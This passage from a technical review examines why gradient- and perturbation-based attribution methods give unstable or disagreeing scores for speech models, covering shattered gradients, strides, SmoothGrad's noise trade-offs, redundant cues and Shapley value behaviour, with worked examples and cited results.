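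Input size alone cannot make audio harder to explain than images, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three times as many as a three-second waveform. The growth with $\sqrt{d}$ weakened and eventually disappeared when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained their networks to resist adversarial changes, although the strongest training lowered accuracy. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with waveforms at different sampling rates.

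### Shattered gradients

A gradient can also change abruptly from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using untrained networks that take and return a single number, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

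Their explanation is based on counting paths through the network. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output on which every unit is active. For two typical inputs, half of the units in each layer are active for the first, half for the second and a quarter for both. A unit that is active for the first input is therefore active for the second with probability one half. A path that contributes to the first gradient also contributes to the second only if its units in all $L$ layers are active for the second input too, so the correlation between the gradients is $1/2^L$.

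Skip (residual) connections let part of the signal bypass each layer, so the correlation falls more slowly, as $(3/4)^L$. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a group of examples, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$.

| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections | Skip connections and batch normalisation |
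|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 50 | less than $10^{-15}$ | 0.0000006 | 0.14 |

These figures describe fully connected networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease as a network learns. The figures also describe typical pairs of inputs, but two almost identical recordings activate almost the same units, so their gradients should be much more alike than the table suggests.

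Smilkov and colleagues found some evidence in a trained image classifier in the same year. They moved in a straight line between two images that looked the same to a person, and the classifier gave the right answer all the way. The derivatives for the three colour values of one pixel still fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They showed this for only one pixel, so it does not establish how common such fluctuations are.

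Much of the early work concerned ReLU networks, whose gradients are constant within regions of the input space and jump at the borders. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that newer models mostly use smooth activation functions. For example, wav2vec 2.0 uses GELU throughout, a rounded version of ReLU whose gradient has no jumps but can still change quickly. The transformer in wav2vec 2.0 also has skip connections, so the $1/2^L$ rate does not describe its behaviour well.

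Shattering would make scores unstable when the recording changes slightly. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, found that attribution maps for audio can shift under inaudible changes while the prediction stays the same. Shattering is one possible cause, but it does not by itself imply that two training runs will produce different scores for the same recording.

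### Strides and pooling

Convolutional networks usually shrink their input as they process it, and this can stamp a regular pattern on the gradient. In a convolution with stride 2, the filter moves two positions at a time instead of one. Herdt and colleagues give an example with an image of 16 × 16 ones and the filter

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With stride 2, the filter covers each 2 × 2 block of pixels once and never overlaps itself. Each pixel therefore meets exactly one of the four weights. If the output is the sum of all the filter's results, the gradient for a pixel is the weight it met. The first four rows and columns of the gradient are

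$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With stride 1, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the edge, giving it a gradient of $1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 2$. All the pixels have the same value, so the pattern under stride 2 comes entirely from the position of the filter.

Max-pooling, another way of shrinking an image, keeps only the largest value in each small block. The whole gradient goes to that value and the others get zero. If a block contains 0.50 and 0.51, the second gets the whole gradient, but raising the first by 0.02 would shift the whole gradient to the first. Average-pooling splits the gradient evenly across the block.

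*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these operations contribute to the grain. The researchers treated each gradient map as an image and separated its coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the share of fine patterns jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so the cause was the architecture rather than anything the network had learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling gave gradients with much less fine detail.

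Their remedy, FORGrad, removes patterns finer than a chosen cutoff from the gradient before computing the attribution scores. For each combination of model and method, they tried many cutoffs on 1,280 images and kept the one with the best faithfulness score. This score compares two tests. One adds pixels to an empty image in order of their attribution scores and measures how quickly the class probability rises, and the other removes pixels in the same order and measures how quickly it falls. The table gives results for ResNet50 on a separate set of images. Lower numbers in the last two columns mean that the attribution scores changed less when noise was added to the image.

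| Method | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Change under noise before | Change under noise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Filtering improved faithfulness for all four methods but did not improve stability for Integrated Gradients. The faithfulness gains are less surprising because Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cutoff to maximise faithfulness. Filtering made almost no difference on a separate measure of whether the scores predict the effect of masking random sets of pixels. It also helped less on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers.

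Herdt and colleagues found a reason to doubt that the fine patterns are only an artefact. They replaced the strided convolutions in several image classifiers with a smoother way of shrinking the image and trained the new layers to imitate the old ones. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. The maps became smoother, but their scores in the deletion test were on average 11.8% higher (lower is better). The researchers think this is probably because some pixels really do affect the output of a strided network more than others. In the example with the 2 × 2 filter, raising a pixel with a gradient of −1 does lower the output, so the checkerboard describes that network correctly.

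### A speech model's front end

The convolutional front end of wav2vec 2.0 uses strides rather than max-pooling. Its 400-sample windows start 320 samples apart, so in each stretch of 320 samples, 80 influence two output vectors and 240 influence only one.

A simplified front end shows what this does to the gradient. Suppose it multiplies the samples in each window by fixed weights $v_0, \dots, v_{399}$ and adds them up, and the model's output is the sum over all windows. A sample at position $r$ within its stretch of 320 has the gradient

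$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} v_r + v_{r+320} & \text{if } r < 80 \\ v_r & \text{if } r \geq 80 \end{cases}$$

The same pattern repeats every 320 samples, or 50 times a second, whatever the recording contains. The real front end has seven nonlinear layers, so its pattern would be less regular and would depend partly on the sound.

An image filter may not remove such a pattern. The checkerboard in a photograph alternates from one pixel to the next, which is much finer than most objects, but an audio pattern that repeats 50 times a second can contain components at 100, 150 and 200 hertz, which overlap with the pitch of human voices. Averaging the gradient over 20 milliseconds would remove the pattern completely, but it would also remove every detail finer than one embedding vector.

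This mechanism may explain why waveform maps are hard to read, but it can't explain the low agreement that Shen and colleagues found between training runs. If $h$ is the CNN embedding, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = J(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the front end. Shen and colleagues froze the front end, so $J(x)$ was identical in all nine models. Any pattern it imposed would have appeared in all nine sets of gradients and should, if anything, have made them more alike. The gradient with respect to the embedding does not pass through the front end at all, and agreement was mostly low there too.

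### Differentiation amplifies rapid variation

A more general explanation does not depend on any particular layer. Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The graph of $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is almost indistinguishable from a straight line, because the sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01. But its derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Differentiation multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, so a fluctuation too small to affect any prediction can dominate the gradient.

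Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) develop this idea for image classifiers in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They warn that their "frequency" differs from the one used in image processing. Confusion is even more likely with audio, because sound itself has frequencies.

| Term used here | What goes up and down | As what changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound frequency | air pressure | time |
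| Map frequency | attribution score | position in the input |
| Value frequency | model output | the value of one input |

The analysis concerns value frequency, which is how many times a model's output rises and falls as one sample goes from its lowest to its highest possible value. Value frequency has no direct connection with whether the recording contains a low hum or a high hiss, so a gradient that exaggerates high value frequencies does not necessarily favour high-pitched sounds.

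*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) connects value frequency with map frequency. When neighbouring inputs are highly correlated, moving across an image means passing through a series of similar values, so if the model's output changes sharply with the value, its gradient also changes sharply from place to place. The paper's theorem requires only that neighbouring inputs are correlated, as audio samples are, but all its experiments used images.

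To test the idea, they trained convolutional networks that differed only in how rounded the ReLU function was. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the average map frequency of the gradient was 0.390 with ordinary ReLU and 0.202 with a rounded version (these values are meaningful only relative to each other). So part of the grain reflected how the network computed its answer, and changing the network removed that part. The smoother networks were also less accurate when trained for longer, which suggests that some of the rapid variation was useful.

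Among the other design choices, depth had little effect on map frequency and skip connections had only a slight one, which is less than the work on shattering might suggest. Batch normalisation increased the frequency considerably. These results make it harder to blame grainy maps on depth, but they do not contradict Balduzzi and colleagues, who compared gradients at different inputs of untrained networks.

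In vision transformers, the activation function made little difference. The average map frequency was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, although the theory predicts a higher frequency with ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that attention layers may not satisfy the theory's assumptions. The results for convolutional ReLU networks may therefore not carry over to wav2vec 2.0, which combines a convolutional front end with a transformer that uses GELU.

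### What SmoothGrad removes

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which cancels fluctuations that are narrow compared with the noise. For a wave of value frequency $\omega$ and amplitude $a$, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces the fluctuation in the gradient to

$$a\,\omega\, e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

Differentiation amplifies rapid variation by the factor $\omega$, while averaging suppresses it through the exponential. The product of the two is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, so the noise level determines which variations dominate the scores. In the example with $\omega = 1000$, a noise level of 0.001 reduces the fluctuation in the gradient from 10 to about 6, and a level of 0.005 removes it almost entirely, leaving the true slope of 1.

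Two analysts who choose different noise levels are therefore measuring different properties of the model. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can give contradictory results when the noise level changes. Adding noise can also push copies of the input outside the valid range, which Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, link to some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps.

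The average is also only an estimate. In the example, the derivative has a standard deviation of about 7 across the noisy copies. With 50 copies, the error of the average is typically $7/\sqrt{50}$, or about 1, which is as large as the slope being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. With few copies, SmoothGrad therefore replaces the instability of the raw gradient with instability from random sampling. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this sampling by smoothing the network's nonlinear parts directly, and reports a speedup of more than a hundredfold.

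Even a perfect average of the gradients describes a smoothed version of the model, not the model that made the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the two models' gradients the explanation gap. The gap matters only if the variation removed by averaging influenced the prediction. In pretrained models, SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency of the attribution maps from 0.263 to 0.247 for ResNet50, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 for a vision transformer.

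### Why image remedies can fail on waveforms

Objects in photographs usually cover connected patches, so a good map of a photograph is fairly smooth. A good gradient for a waveform may have to oscillate as fast as the sound itself. Take a model that detects a 2,000-hertz tone by computing

$$f(x) = \sum_t w_t x_t, \qquad w_t = \cos(2\pi t/8)$$

At 16,000 samples a second, one cycle of the tone lasts 8 samples. The gradient is $w_t$, which oscillates 2,000 times a second. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 1,000 hertz would reduce the gradient to zero, even though the model responds only to the tone. Summing the signed gradients within 20-millisecond frames would also give zero, because each frame contains 40 complete cycles, each of which sums to zero.

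Multiplying the gradient by the input before smoothing avoids this loss. If the recording contains the tone $x_t = w_t$, gradient times input gives $w_t^2$, which is never negative and averages one half, so smoothing the products shows where the tone is. For images, Muzellec and colleagues instead recommend filtering the gradient before computing the scores, because this gave them better results than filtering the finished map. On a waveform, that order could remove the evidence for every sound above the cutoff, including most of a hissing "s".

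Even for images, fine detail is not always noise. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution method that can emphasise either the coarse or the fine structure of a photograph. Emphasising fine structure gave better results for two of the five classifiers tested.

SmoothGrad has a different problem with speech, because a common noise level for images, 10% of the input's range, can be too high. A waveform with peaks at −1 and 1 has a range of 2, so the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a power of 0.04. Most of a speech recording is quiet compared with its peaks. If the recording's standard deviation is 0.15, its power is 0.0225, and the noise has nearly twice the power of the voice. The resulting scores would describe how the model handles very noisy recordings. An analyst would need a much lower noise level, and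 a level suited to loud vowels could still drown out soft consonants.

### Separating the stable part of a transformer's gradient

A newer approach tries to remove the unstable part of the gradient without blurring everything else. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, observe that most layers of a vision transformer multiply their input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. In an attention layer, for example, the matrix contains the attention weights. If such a layer computes $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, with a constant $B$, its derivative has two parts:

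$$DF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effect with the matrix fixed}} + \underbrace{\big(DL(X)\big)X}_{\text{effect of changes in the matrix}}$$

The second part can vary far more than the first. For example, with a single input and $L(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the first part stays between 0.99 and 1.01, while near $x = 1$ the second ranges from about −10 to 10. DAVE drops the second part, then averages the first over small rotations and shifts of the image and over added noise.

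In one test of whether the highest-scored location fell on the right object, DAVE scored 65.8% on the vision transformer DeiT-III, the best competing method 53.8%, SmoothGrad 31.5%, and gradient times input 30.0%. The small gap between the last two suggests that adding noise to the input does little to improve gradients in transformers, which is consistent with the tiny effect that Mehrpanah and colleagues measured.

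The part that DAVE drops is sometimes relevant. If a sound matters because it directs a speech model's attention to a particular word, some of its influence comes from changing the attention weights. The tests measured whether maps pointed at objects and how well they predicted the effect of removing pixels, rather than whether maps agreed between training runs. Wróbel and colleagues worked only with images, but the same decomposition could be applied to the 12 transformer layers of wav2vec2-base.

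### Speech methods that do not use derivatives

In the speech experiment, feature ablation was generally less reliable than Integrated Gradients, even though it never computes a gradient. This suggests that faulty derivatives were not the main reason for the low agreement.

Integrated Gradients averages many gradients, but this barely smoothed the maps in the image experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues. The average map frequency for the ReLU network was 0.396 with Integrated Gradients and 0.390 with the plain gradient. The method's advantage on speech may therefore come less from averaging, which might favour the derivative explanation, than from the loudness pattern that all nine sets of scores share.

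Smoothing does not remove the disagreement between separately trained image classifiers either. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) still found differences with both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Shen and colleagues did not include SmoothGrad in their comparison. A direct test on speech would apply it to the nine models, averaging over increasing numbers of noisy copies of each input. If erratic derivatives cause the disagreement, ISA should rise well above the level for Saliency as the sampling error shrinks.

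## Second explanation: redundant features divide or hide the credit

The low agreement between training runs may instead come from the recordings. If a recording contains the same evidence many times, no single part matters much to the prediction. Even an accurate method that scores the parts one by one then has very little to measure.

### Copies of one feature

Suppose a linear model receives $n$ copies of the same feature $x$:

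$$f = w_1x + w_2x + \dots + w_nx = (w_1 + \dots + w_n)\,x$$

If the correct total is $\beta$, any weights that add up to $\beta$ predict equally well. The model could put all of $\beta$ on one copy, divide it equally, or put $5\beta$ on one copy and $-4\beta$ on another.

Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights, usually on the sum of their squares. To see which split this favours, write each weight as $w_j = \beta/n + u_j$, where the deviations $u_j$ add up to zero. Then

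$$\sum_j w_j^2 = \frac{\beta^2}{n} + \frac{2\beta}{n}\sum_j u_j + \sum_j u_j^2 = \frac{\beta^2}{n} + \sum_j u_j^2$$

The total is smallest when every $u_j$ is zero, so the smallest-norm solution gives each copy a weight of $\beta/n$. With $\beta = 1$ and 100 copies, each weight is 0.01.

Saliency returns $w_j$ for this model. Gradient times input returns $w_jx$, as do Shapley values and feature ablation when the fill is zero. These scores are faithful to the weights, but the predictions determine only the sum of the weights, so two models with identical predictions can have completely different scores.

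Without a penalty, the split depends on the starting weights. Each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to every weight, because the copies always have the same value, so the initial differences between the weights never change. If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the final weights have the same standard deviation. For 100 copies and $\beta = 1$, the final weights have an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, and their ranking depends entirely on the random starting values.

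Some neighbouring audio samples are nearly identical. Take two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Moving weight $\delta$ from one to the other changes the prediction by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$, which has a variance of $2\delta^2(1-\rho)$. For adjacent samples of a 200-hertz tone, $\rho$ is 0.997. Replacing the weights (0.5, 0.5) with (1, 0) therefore changes the predictions by only about 4% of their own standard deviation, so the training loss is nearly the same for both.

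### When any one cue is enough

In a linear model, every copy of a feature adds to the output. Classifiers often saturate instead, so once there is enough evidence, more of it doesn't change the output. In an extreme case, a model outputs 1 if at least one of $n$ cues is present and 0 otherwise.

Feature ablation removes one cue at a time and leaves the other $n-1$ in place. The output stays at 1, so every cue scores zero, even though the model uses only these cues.

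The Shapley value is each cue's average effect on the output when the cues start out masked and are restored in a random order. The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the first cue is restored and stays there. Each cue is equally likely to come first, so each gets $1/n$.

A regression in the style of LIME keeps each cue with probability one half and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficient of a cue is then the average output when the cue is present minus the average when it is masked. The first average is 1. In the second, the output is 0 only if the mask also hides all the other cues, which happens with probability $2^{-(n-1)}$. The coefficient is

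$$\phi_j = 1 - \big(1 - 2^{-(n-1)}\big) = 2^{-(n-1)}$$

With 10 cues, this is 1/512, or about 0.002. The output is 0 for one mask in 1,024, which gives it a standard deviation of about 0.031. The on-off variable for one cue has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 masks, the standard error of the coefficient is

$$\frac{0.031}{0.5 \times \sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.002$$

The error is as large as the quantity being estimated. In about 38% of runs, none of the 1,000 masks hides all ten cues, so the output never changes and every coefficient is exactly zero. If just one mask hides all ten, each cue gets a coefficient of about 0.002, but so do about half of the irrelevant segments, because the same mask hides them too.

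Masks that keep more of the recording make the problem worse. If each of the $n$ cues stays with probability $q$, the coefficient is $(1-q)^{n-1}$. For $q = 0.8$ and 10 cues, it is about 0.0000005. LIME's weighting has a similar effect because it gives the least weight to the most heavily masked recordings.

The table compares these results with those from two other models. One is the linear model with equal weights on ten copies and a total effect of 1. The other outputs 1 only if all ten cues are present.

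| Method | Ten copies, linear model | Any one of ten cues is enough | All ten cues are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Regression with half the cues masked | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Shapley value is the same for all three models. *InstaSHAP* (2025), which studies how Shapley values treat correlated inputs, gives the general rule that Shapley values divide the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved, whether those features duplicate one another or work only in combination. Ten equal Shapley scores of 0.1 therefore do not show that a model has redundant cues. Ablating one cue at a time can help, since each cue scores 0 when any one of them is enough and 1 when the model needs all ten.

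Gradient scores depend on how the network computes its answer. Let $x_j$ be the strength of cue $j$, between 0 and 1. The formulas $1 - \prod_j(1 - x_j)$ and $\max_j x_j$ both return 1 if any cue is fully present and 0 if all are absent. With the product formula and all cues at full strength, saliency is zero, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each cue

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{n}$$

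When the model takes the maximum over cues, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the strongest one. Suppose one training run gives the third cue a strength of 0.91 and the others 0.90, while another run gives the seventh cue 0.91 and the others 0.90. All the credit moves from the third cue to the seventh, although the two models respond almost identically to any mask.

### What Shapley values do with spare evidence

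A feature can have a positive Shapley value even if the model would lose nothing without it. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates this with three variables in a chain, where $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add no information, yet the Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. Each redundant variable gets credit from the orderings in which it comes before $X_3$.

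Zheng and Raskutti want to select variables, so they replace the average over orderings with the minimum, which is zero for any variable that the others make redundant. Ten interchangeable cues would all score zero, and discarding every cue with that score would leave nothing. Their selection rule assumes a single smallest set of sufficient variables, but exact copies create more than one.

Repetition also changes how much credit other evidence gets. Suppose a model can recognise a speaker from either the voice alone or a name spoken once. If the analyst treats the voice and the name as two features, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the analyst instead cuts the recording so that nine segments contain the voice and one contains the name, the name gets 0.1 and the voice segments get 0.9 between them, even though the model is the same. *What makes you unique?* (2021) uses Shapley values to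 measure how far each variable helps to identify a person in a dataset, and it describes a related case in which duplicating a variable lowers its value but does not bring it to zero.

### How much evidence is enough

Real classifiers are unlikely to need just one cue out of ten. If the model outputs 1 when at least $k$ of the $n$ cues are present, a cue makes a difference only when exactly $k-1$ of the others are there. With half the cues masked, the regression coefficient is

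$$\phi_j = \binom{n-1}{k-1}\,2^{-(n-1)}$$

For 10 cues, each cue's regression coefficient rises from 0.002 when one cue is enough to 0.018 when two are required, 0.07 for three and 0.25 for five. With 1,000 masks, the standard error for five is about 0.02, so the coefficient would be easy to distinguish from zero. Feature ablation still gives each cue zero in all of these cases, and the Shapley value is still 0.1.

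Any spare evidence can therefore cause ablation to miss the importance of the cues a model uses. A LIME-style regression misses it only if the number of cues the model needs is far from the number that a typical mask keeps. How badly redundancy affects LIME on speech therefore depends on what fraction of a recording the model needs.

### Neighbouring samples and repeated evidence

Neighbouring samples are correlated over a few milliseconds, and this correlation mainly affects methods that score samples or very short segments. Saliency and Integrated Gradients divide the credit among near-copies, as in the linear model. Masking 10 milliseconds of a 200-hertz vowel removes two cycles but leaves nearly identical cycles on either side. If the analyst treats neighbouring samples as one unit, the way credit is divided among them no longer matters.

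A speaker's voice, in contrast, is present throughout the recording, so masking one vowel or word leaves the same voice in the others. Ablation therefore gives scores near zero, unless the masked segments are so large that too little of the voice remains to identify the speaker. This would also explain why masking words raised agreement for spoken commands but not for speaker identity.

Research on speaker verification, in which a model decides whether two recordings have the same speaker, gives a rough idea of how much information about a voice repeats within a recording. Performance is usually measured by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. Jung, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *DAME* that a standard network had an equal error rate of 1.02% when it compared full recordings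 and 4.33% when it compared five seconds of speech with one second. On a harder set of comparisons, the rates were 2.03% and 6.57%. One second was usually enough to make the right decision, although more speech clearly helped.

Other models need more of the recording. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 8.3% on one-second segments for a method designed for them, 54.8% lower than the baseline's. The baseline's rate on these segments is therefore about 18%, compared with about 1% on full recordings.

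Evidence about the speaker is much weaker in a single frame. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FineSpeaker* that one frame contains limited speaker information, and that models can tell speakers apart by combining many frames even when each is sensitive to the words and the recording conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *How phonemes contribute to deep speaker models?* that the importance of different speech sounds varied greatly between speakers, and that fricatives such as "s" were among the least important overall.

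In a three-second recording, two or three one-second stretches may therefore each be enough to identify the speaker, but the 149 embedding vectors would not each be enough. For segments of 10 or 20 milliseconds, it is better to assume that identification requires many cues out of a much larger number. Ablation would still give scores near zero, but LIME would fail completely only if the required share of cues were small.

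### Small parts of a clip that suffice

Several groups have looked for parts of a recording that are enough to produce the original output. In an early example, *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) ranked frames of 512 samples with LIME and added them in order until the speech recogniser returned the right transcription. But a transcription depends on every word, so it probably leaves less room for redundancy than a single label does.

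*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (Kelly and Chockler, January 2026) analyzes audio classifiers causally. Its tool, FreqReX, takes the Fourier transform of a whole clip and removes different groups of frequencies to estimate how much each frequency matters. It then adds frequencies in order of importance until the classifier returns the original class. The class has to stay the same for several more steps, with at least half the original confidence.

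They applied the tool to five music classifiers and 1,000 clips of 30 seconds, each with about 240,000 frequencies. The table gives the average percentage of frequencies that was enough to produce the original genre prediction, for five of the ten genres.

| Model | Classical | Hip-hop | Blues | Disco | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 0.37 | 4.67 | 3.68 | 7.93 | 21.90 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.11 | 1.85 | 6.27 | 11.26 | 27.19 |
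| DistilHuBERT, version 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1.22 | 17.78 | 40.39 |
| DistilHuBERT, version 2 | 2.22 | 0.11 | 2.03 | 21.45 | 27.25 |
| Whisper | 0.20 | 1.14 | 0.26 | 41.23 | 10.51 |

The smallest figure, 0.11%, is about 260 frequencies. Each frequency in the Fourier transform of a clip spans all 30 seconds, so although the experiment shows that the classifiers can work without most frequencies, it doesn't show that they can work without most time steps.

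Some classes may also need little evidence because the model predicts them by default when the input contains little information. When Kelly and Chockler removed the sufficient and necessary frequencies from the clips, Wav2Vec2 and Whisper most often classified what was left as classical. Classical is also the genre for which these two models needed the fewest frequencies, and this default may explain why a few hundred were enough.

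A small sufficient part of a clip shows redundancy only if the rest of the clip is also sufficient. Otherwise, that part may be the only evidence. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026), a follow-up study from April, provides some evidence on this. For each clip, FreqReX found one set of frequencies that was sufficient and another that was both sufficient and necessary, meaning that removing it changed the class. On recordings of real and faked speech, the two sets usually had different sizes. If the tool had to add frequencies to a sufficient set to make it necessary, the clip must have kept its class without the original set, so it contained two separate sufficient sets.

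Default labels also complicate this result. All three detectors of faked speech classified near silence as real, so the remainder of a real recording could keep its label without containing any evidence for it. The inference is safer for recordings classified as fake. Kelly and Chockler expect most clips to have several sufficient sets, but they extracted only one from each.

A set that was enough for one accurate classifier was often not enough for another. For music, other models assigned the same genre about 26% of the time, and for emotions in speech, each model's average was between 11% and 25%. The models came from several architectures, so we can't use these figures to predict how often nine training runs of one architecture would agree.

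#### Counting the alternatives in images

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) counted the separate patches of a photograph that were each enough to keep its original label when everything else was masked. With the classifier ResNet50, they found at least two non-overlapping patches in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs and at least four in 47%. When each patch also had to preserve 90% of the original confidence, 48% of the photographs had two or more. The patches covered about 8% of the image on average. They found fewer alternative patches for a vision transformer than for ResNet50.

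In one photograph of a tennis player, two patches showing parts of the racket were each enough for the label "racket". A patch of the player's shorts was also enough, with slightly higher confidence. A method that reported only one patch could easily omit the shorts, and two such methods could report different patches and both be correct.

The number of alternatives grows very quickly when a model needs several cues. If any 5 of 10 cues are enough, there are 252 smallest sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues prove how large the number can get with a similar example, a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image is green.

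#### Dropping parts of the audio inside the model

The best evidence for redundancy over time comes from attempts to make audio models faster by discarding part of their input. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Token Pruning in Audio Transformers*, tested a transformer that identifies one of 1,251 speakers from patches of a spectrogram. At each of three layers, they discarded the half of the remaining patches that received the least attention, which left one eighth at the end. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.3%.

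In a separate test, they discarded patches by loudness after the first layer. The model still identified 94.4% of speakers correctly without the quietest 56% of patches, but only 66.2% without the loudest 19%. The latter is still far above chance, so the quieter patches contain a good deal of evidence about the voice, but they are clearly not interchangeable with the loud ones.

*Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models* (Gibier, Duroselle and colleagues, 2025) includes random selections of audio vectors in its comparison. Audio Flamingo 3, a model that describes recordings and answers questions about them, scored 0.50 on a measure of caption quality with all of its audio vectors, 0.42 with a random quarter of them, and 0.37 with a random tenth. It scored only 0.12 with the half that received the least attention. Most small selections worked fairly well, but a much larger one that left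 out the important vectors did not.

Speech was less redundant than other sounds in the same model. When Gibier and colleagues kept only the best tenth of the vectors, accuracy fell from 66% to 50% on questions about speech, but only from 80% to 77% on questions about other sounds.

Both pruning studies probably overstate how redundant the recording itself is. By the time they discard a vector, attention layers have already copied some of its information into the others. Lee and Lee's results show the size of this effect. Discarding the loudest patches after the eleventh layer instead of the first left accuracy at 94.1%. In their main experiment, they also retrained the model with the pruning in place, so it could learn to work with fewer vectors.

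Some languages mark a speaker's gender in the grammar, so a speech translation model has to choose a gendered form. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) masked between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram, starting with the features that had the highest attribution scores, and changed the chosen gender in 37% to 47% of examples. Redundant vocal cues would explain why the choice stayed the same in the rest, but so would scores that missed the important features, or a model that tends to choose one grammatical gender whatever the voice sounds like.

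### Thin credit can still be stable

Redundancy alone makes scores small, and it takes some source of noise to make them change. The low scores may be correct. When any one of ten cues is enough, the exact Shapley value of each cue is always 0.1, and ablating a single cue always gives a score of exactly zero. Any two models that work this way also get the same scores. Zheng and Raskutti count stability under correlation among the strengths of Shapley values, and they describe methods that leave out one variable at a time as less stable.

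Redundancy reduces the amount of noise needed to make attributions disagree between runs. Inter-seed agreement (ISA) depends on how large the true differences between positions are relative to the noise in their scores. If both are normally distributed and the noise is independent in each run, ISA is about 0.65 when the true differences have twice the spread of the noise. If the credit at each position is then divided among twice as many positions, the true differences halve, and with the same noise ISA falls to about 0.44. Halving the differences again lowers it to 0.28, not far above the chance level of 0.2. If all the true scores are equal, ISA is at chance however small the noise.

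For the deterministic methods, the noise has to come from differences between the trained models, but the linear example does not explain why the speech models would differ. In that example, copies end up with different weights in different runs only if they start with different weights, and all nine speech models started from the same pretrained transformer. Changing the order of the training examples would make no difference, because every step changes all the copies by the same amount. The disagreement would have to come from the randomly initialised classification head, other random elements of training, or the ways in which a transformer differs from a linear model.

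Redundancy also fails to predict which task had the highest agreement. A speaker's gender should be among the most redundant properties of a recording, since almost any vowel gives some evidence of it. Yet among the tests that did not mask whole words, Shen and colleagues found the highest agreement for gender. This may be because the evidence is repeated throughout the recording but is stronger in some parts than others. If gender depends mostly on the loud parts of speech, as speaker identity did in Lee and Lee's test, nine models could agree on those parts even though each has more evidence than it needs.

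## Third explanation: perturbation effects are badly estimated and the fill adds its own

Perturbation methods can give unstable scores even when a model relies on clear evidence in one part of a recording. LIME and sampling-based Shapley methods estimate each segment's effect from a limited number of random masks, so their scores contain sampling error. The model also responds to the fill that replaces the masked segments, as well as to the remaining sound. Using more masks reduces the sampling error but does not remove the fill's effect on the scores.

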